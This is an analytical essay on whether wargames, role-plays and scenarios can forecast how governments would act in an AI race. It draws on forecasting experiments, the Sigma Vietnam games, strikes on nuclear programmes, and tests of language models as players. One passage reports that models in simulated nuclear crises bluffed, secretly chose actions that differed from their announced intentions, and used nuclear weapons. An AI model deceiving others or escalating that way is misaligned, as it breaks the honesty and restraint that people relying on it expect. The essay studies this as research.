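Participants in Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's games and the Ottawa discussions who were thinking on behalf of a government losing the AI race sometimes expected it to attack. How seriously to take this depends on how well role-players and scenario writers have predicted real decisions. Nobody can test that on an AI race yet, but researchers have tested it on other disputes, and there is a long record of how governments responded when a rival was trying to build a nuclear bomb.

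### Role-play against expert judgement

The most direct test used real disputes with the names disguised. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) gave people a short list of possible decisions and asked which one the parties had reached. Some were game theorists, and others were students relying on their own judgement. Other students role-played the parties, and Green counted the decision they reached as a forecast.

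Acting out the disputes produced far more accurate forecasts than thinking about them. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for four of the eight disputes and the average for all eight.

| Dispute | Guessing at random | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students in role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Takeover of an American telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
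| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Average of all eight | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Game theorists forecast no better than students, and neither experience nor extra time improved their forecasts. Yet when Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including business school alumni and police educators, how accurate each method would be, their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

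Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports a similar result for experts in general. Their unaided forecasts of eight real conflicts were little better than novices', and neither group did much better than guessing. This is a problem for written scenarios, in which the writers alone decide what every government will do, though *AI 2027* also drew on tabletop exercises.

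Critics of Green's first study, which covered fewer disputes, suggested that some conflicts suit game theory better than others. Green therefore added three of the types that game theorists seemed to prefer. The game theorists' accuracy on those rose to 39%, but role-play still reached 63%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the first study was biased in the game theorists' favour, so the real advantage of role-play is probably larger. Armstrong later worked with Green on some of the data, so this assessment isn't fully independent.

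The results support AI wargames less than they appear to. Only one of the eight disputes was between states, and Green ran ten role-plays of it. Every list of options also included the right answer, but staff writing options for a game about superintelligence can't be sure that theirs will.

Mistakes also add up over a long game. If each decision has a 62% chance of matching what the real government would do, and the chances are independent, a game with four decisions gets all of them right only

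0.62⁴ ≈ 15%

of the time. The early moves in a wargame therefore deserve more trust than the ending, even if the players are good at their roles.

Combining role-plays by several groups makes predictions more accurate. Green did this for each dispute and got the right answer for seven of the eight. But it helps only if the groups make different mistakes, and groups that start from the same briefing, with the same forecast of AI progress, will tend to make the same ones.

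### The Sigma games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967, the Pentagon ran a series of Vietnam wargames called Sigma. The players included senior officials who were helping to decide the real policy. According to Schneider and Ganz's *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (2024), the American side repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, even though the scenarios, rules and players changed.

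In one 1964 wargame, General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that year, led the team playing North Vietnam. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that his team responded to American pressure by sending more troops into the South. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse state than ever.

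The real war went much the same way. America began sustained bombing in early 1965, North Vietnam didn't give in, and Saigon fell ten years later. The games also indicated that America would need up to 500,000 troops and that the war would cause enormous discontent at home, according to the Hoover Institution (2024), which holds documents from six of them.

Some of the other successes are less impressive. The Hoover Institution credits the games with predicting when Marines would land at Da Nang. But the organisers of the September 1964 game had included an order to send the Marines, dated 26 February 1965, in the opening scenario. The first Marines landed on 8 March. This probably shows that the organisers knew the military's plans, since the players hadn't yet made a move.

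The same game ended with the American team planning landings in North Vietnam and air raids on China. Washington never went that far, though the real crisis hadn't escalated as much as the one in the game. The players went too far even although they had correctly judged that bombing wouldn't break North Vietnam. An AI wargame could easily go wrong in the same way, with players who are right that sabotage wouldn't stop a rival but much too willing to follow it with missile strikes.

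Sigma is also famous partly because its predictions were right. People write fewer articles about Pentagon games whose predictions were wrong, so one success is weak evidence about wargames in general.

The games did lead some players to lose confidence in bombing, including John McCone, who ran the CIA, and George Ball, a senior State Department official. Ball asked the secretary of state why Washington was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they wouldn't work. But National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy, Air Force General Curtis LeMay and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games. One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to air power. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage.

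The sources differ on whether the warning reached President Johnson. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president. Kempster reports that the president probably read the larger study that included the 1964 game. Robert Johnson, the State Department official in charge of that study, later explained that policymakers felt they had no alternative. He said a negotiated settlement would probably have led to a Communist takeover, and his committee couldn't suggest a strategy that would prevent one.

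A president losing an AI race might similarly order an attack on the rival's data centres because every other option looked like defeat, even if advisers had shown convincingly that the attack would fail.

### What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapons programme is probably the closest historical parallel to a visible AI buildup. A rival can often detect the programme before it succeeds, expects to be worse off once it does, and may have only a few years to stop it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons.

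Most of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel. They evidently didn't count American strikes on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998, between the two Gulf wars. Governments considered attacks much more often than they carried them out.

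| State considering an attack | Target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | China | Held back, partly because of the military costs |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa | Asked Washington for help, didn't get it and held back |
| Israel, 1981 | Iraq | Bombed the Osirak reactor |
| India, 1982–87 | Pakistan | Approved a raid, then called it off |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | Made a deal |
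| Israel, 2007 | Syria | Bombed a reactor after President Bush declined to |
| Israel and the United States, 2025 | Iran | Bombed several sites |

Excluding Iran, Fuhrmann describes seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear programme but didn't. Adding Israel's two strikes gives two attacks in nine cases, or 22%. The true share is probably lower, because governments have good reason to keep abandoned plans secret. But including the Israeli and American attacks on Iran raises the calculated share to four in eleven, or 36%. With so few cases, the events of a single month can change the estimate a lot.

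The record shows more clearly which programmes are in danger of attack. The attacker and its target have usually fought before, and the target is usually authoritarian. Israel needed to destroy only one important site in Iraq and one in Syria. The giant computing site that holds much of China's AI capacity in *AI 2027* would be a tempting target for the same reason.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found statistically that fear of retaliation or international condemnation doesn't generally prevent attacks on nuclear programs. States accept severe consequences if they find a rival's bomb threatening enough. In some individual cases, however, American officials worried about the military consequences of attacking China and North Korea, and Indian officials worried about condemnation. Both findings can be true if such fears stop some attacks but aren't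 the main reason states attack one country and not another.

Iran is a rare case where a forecast from this record can be checked. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear sites was less likely than media coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some of them possibly secret. In June 2025, Israel attacked and the United States joined in.

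The forecast may have been reasonable. If the chance of an attack had been 5% a year (an invented figure), an attack would have been unlikely in any given year, but the chance of at least one in 13 years would have been about 49%. Israel and Iran had also fired missiles at each other in 2024, which brought them closer to the usual pattern. A tabletop exercise begins when the crisis does, so it leaves out the years of waiting beforehand.

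The reactions to these attacks also varied. According to the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated, but Iran launched large and mostly ineffective attacks on Israel. In 2026, when the United States and Israel were again at war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. A planner who had studied only Iraq and Syria would have badly underestimated the danger from Iran.

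An attack can also make the target more determined. According to the Belfer Center, Iraq tried far harder to get nuclear weapons after Israel bombed Osirak. A strike on data centres that mostly served ordinary customers might persuade a government to start the crash programme the attacker feared.

Covert attacks are much more common. Horschig's *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2024) identified 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, including sabotage, cyberattacks and, most commonly, assassinations. A Georgia Tech data set of people working on nine national programmes includes scientists whom rival states captured, threatened, injured or killed. The AI Futures Project's games fit this record fairly well, since all of them included cyberattacks and only a few included open war. But AI exercises seldom seem to consider attacks on researchers, and the history suggests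 they should.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

America and China are unlike most of these targets because either could respond with nuclear weapons. States have occasionally considered attacking a nuclear-armed country's programme. Some prominent Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union thought seriously about striking China in 1969, and Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona site after the Osirak raid, but none of these attacks took place.

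Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, and Iran targeted it in 2025, but both countries were already under attack. Fuhrmann gives no example of a country starting a war by bombing the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival.

Three cases of restraint are encouraging, but they can't rule out a high risk of attack. Even if states in this position attacked half the time, all three would have a one-in-eight chance of holding back.

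The motive to attack may also be stronger with AI. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from getting a deterrent. A country that fears its rival's superintelligence may expect to lose the deterrent it already has, which would make waiting look much worse. But an attack could bring nuclear retaliation at once, while the danger from superintelligence would still be a forecast.

Nuclear weapons seem to offer less protection against covert attacks, such as the 2022 cyberattacks on American national laboratories that Horschig cites. The nuclear record therefore supports the lower steps of the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* much better than missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres.

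### Who plays China

Most of the people who play China in these exercises are American or European. Green's experiments suggest that this may matter less than it seems. Students, presumably with no experience of government, played the Iraqi and Syrian governments, and nine out of ten role-plays ended the way the real dispute did. Wheeler's American team also correctly judged how stubborn North Vietnam was.

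In both cases, however, the players knew that Iraq wanted water and that North Vietnam wanted to take over South Vietnam. An American playing China has to guess whether the Chinese government wants superintelligence at all, and the briefing usually starts with a race, which assumes that it does.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine articles, videos, blog posts and discussions from the days after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Many of them left out China, the scenario's fictional Chinese AI company DeepCent, and the rivalry with America. One article, which ran on both Sina Finance and the news site The Paper, printed a timeline of the scenario without any of the Chinese events. A video with Chinese subtitles used only the early part of a podcast interview with two of the scenario's authors and stopped before they discussed the race with China.

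Some people discussed the rivalry in a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, that had about 155,000 views. Many contributors objected to the scenario's portrayal of China as a villain. Others called the scenario semi-science fiction or suspected that its real purpose was to influence American policy. A few wanted Beijing to take a harder line. A columnist on Tencent News jokingly asked whether China, which the scenario predicted would "wake up" in mid-2026, hadn't woken up already.

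The *AI 2027* website remained accessible in China, so officials apparently hadn't tried to suppress the scenario. The gaps in Chinese coverage probably come mostly from writers censoring themselves. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* suggests watching for stricter censorship as a sign that Beijing has begun to treat AGI as a security matter. This sign would be hard to interpret, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a writer, an editor or the state removed a passage.

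Nine items from the first few days are weak evidence of what China's leaders think, and officials can read the English version. But they give American organisers reason to doubt the opening briefing in their wargames. A Chinese player might reject the idea that the two countries are racing, or see American chip controls as the start of the conflict and a Chinese buildup as the response. The game would then be about something other than what the organisers planned, from the first turn.

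Using Chinese players wouldn't completely solve the problem. Someone who avoids mentioning Taiwan and coups in a blog post may be just as careful in a game, particularly with colleagues in the room. Former officials might be more candid in a private session, and comparing their choices with those of Americans given the same briefing would show how much the players' nationality matters.

### Language models as players

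An organiser who can't recruit Chinese officials can use a language model to play them, as the organisers of Red Kraken did. Models can play the same game hundreds of times, so they would be very useful if they made roughly the same choices as people.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of language models with human players, had mixed results. It gave 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, a crisis between America and China near the Taiwan Strait, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8.

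The simulated discussions were much less realistic. The players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did. This is a serious flaw in a stand-in for a government, because roles are assigned so that a hawk and a dove will give different advice. But the models tested are now very old, so the study is mainly useful as an example of how to test newer ones.

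In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more capable models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides reflected on the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models bluffed, reasoned about each other's beliefs and sometimes used nuclear weapons. None ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

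Real leaders sometimes give way. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and America secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. If players never conceded, almost any simulated AI race would end badly, so even a hundred such games would show very little about whether Washington and Beijing could reach a deal.

The language model in another game had nearly the opposite fault. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

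ChatGPT played coherently and caused trouble for the NATO players. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged video of the incident. The NATO players disagreed about whether to press on. But Russia experts thought ChatGPT was too rational and measured. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of anger, and its plans never ran into the delays, corruption and bad information that real armed forces suffer from. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

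Wolfe thinks this caution came partly from the instructions, which penalised escalation, and partly from the text such models train on. Organisers can therefore get a reckless or a careful opponent depending on the model and how they set up the game. Until somebody compares that opponent's behaviour with a real government's, it isn't evidence of how a real government would act.

Researchers could test models with Green's method by giving them disguised descriptions of past crises and counting how often they reach the real decision. Green excluded forecasters who recognised a dispute, but models are trained on a great deal of history and might recognise one without mentioning it. Crises that ended after a model's training would make a fairer test.

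Models can already help in a more modest way, by showing how much a game's rules affect its outcome. An organiser could run 200 games with a deadline and 200 without, which would take years with human players. Payne's games suggest that a deadline could make a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because the deadline made a rather passive player more calculating and hawkish. Claude won all its games without a deadline and only a third of those with one.

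### What the design rewards

Human players probably respond to deadlines too, and most AI exercises have one. Two Moonshots gives China twelve months, and players of Intelligence Rising know the game is nearly over when somebody is about to deploy transformative AI. A game about a race also tends to produce a race, because the rules give players budgets and research to spend and players learn from the briefing that a rival is doing the same.

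Even the list of options can create an apparent finding. If staff give players four ways to act against China and the option to wait, groups choosing at random among the five would act 80% of the time, so the same rate among real groups would be no evidence that they preferred action. Green reports how often random guessing would be right in each dispute, and AI exercises would be easier to interpret if their organisers also reported what random choice would produce.

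Time pressure has a similar effect. Players who have only an afternoon usually want to act, while real governments often do nothing for years. India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant on and off from 1982 to 1987 but never did. An exercise could test restraint more realistically by including some turns in which little happens, or alarming reports that turn out to be wrong, though it would be duller to play.

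Organisers often say they aren't trying to predict anything. Girven, for example, says the aim of RAND's exercises is preparedness. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Hoover, said at a 2024 event on Sigma that people shouldn't judge a game by whether it predicts the future. In her view, games help researchers understand uncertainty, the reasoning behind decisions and the beliefs people bring to them.

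A scenario that never comes true can still be useful as a rehearsal, just as a fire drill is useful even if the building never burns down. But officials have time for only a few exercises, so they need some idea of how likely different crises are when choosing which to rehearse. They also need some idea of how a rival would respond, because rehearsing against the wrong response could leave them overconfident.

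Organisers could test preparedness as well. They could ask officials to write down what they would do in a crisis, run the exercise, and six months later put the same question to them and to a similar group who hadn't played. Better still, they could check whether anyone had set up the back channel to Beijing or written the emergency plan that the players said they needed. Sigma would have had mixed results on such a test, because it changed Ball's and McCone's minds but Bundy and McNamara went on supporting the bombing.
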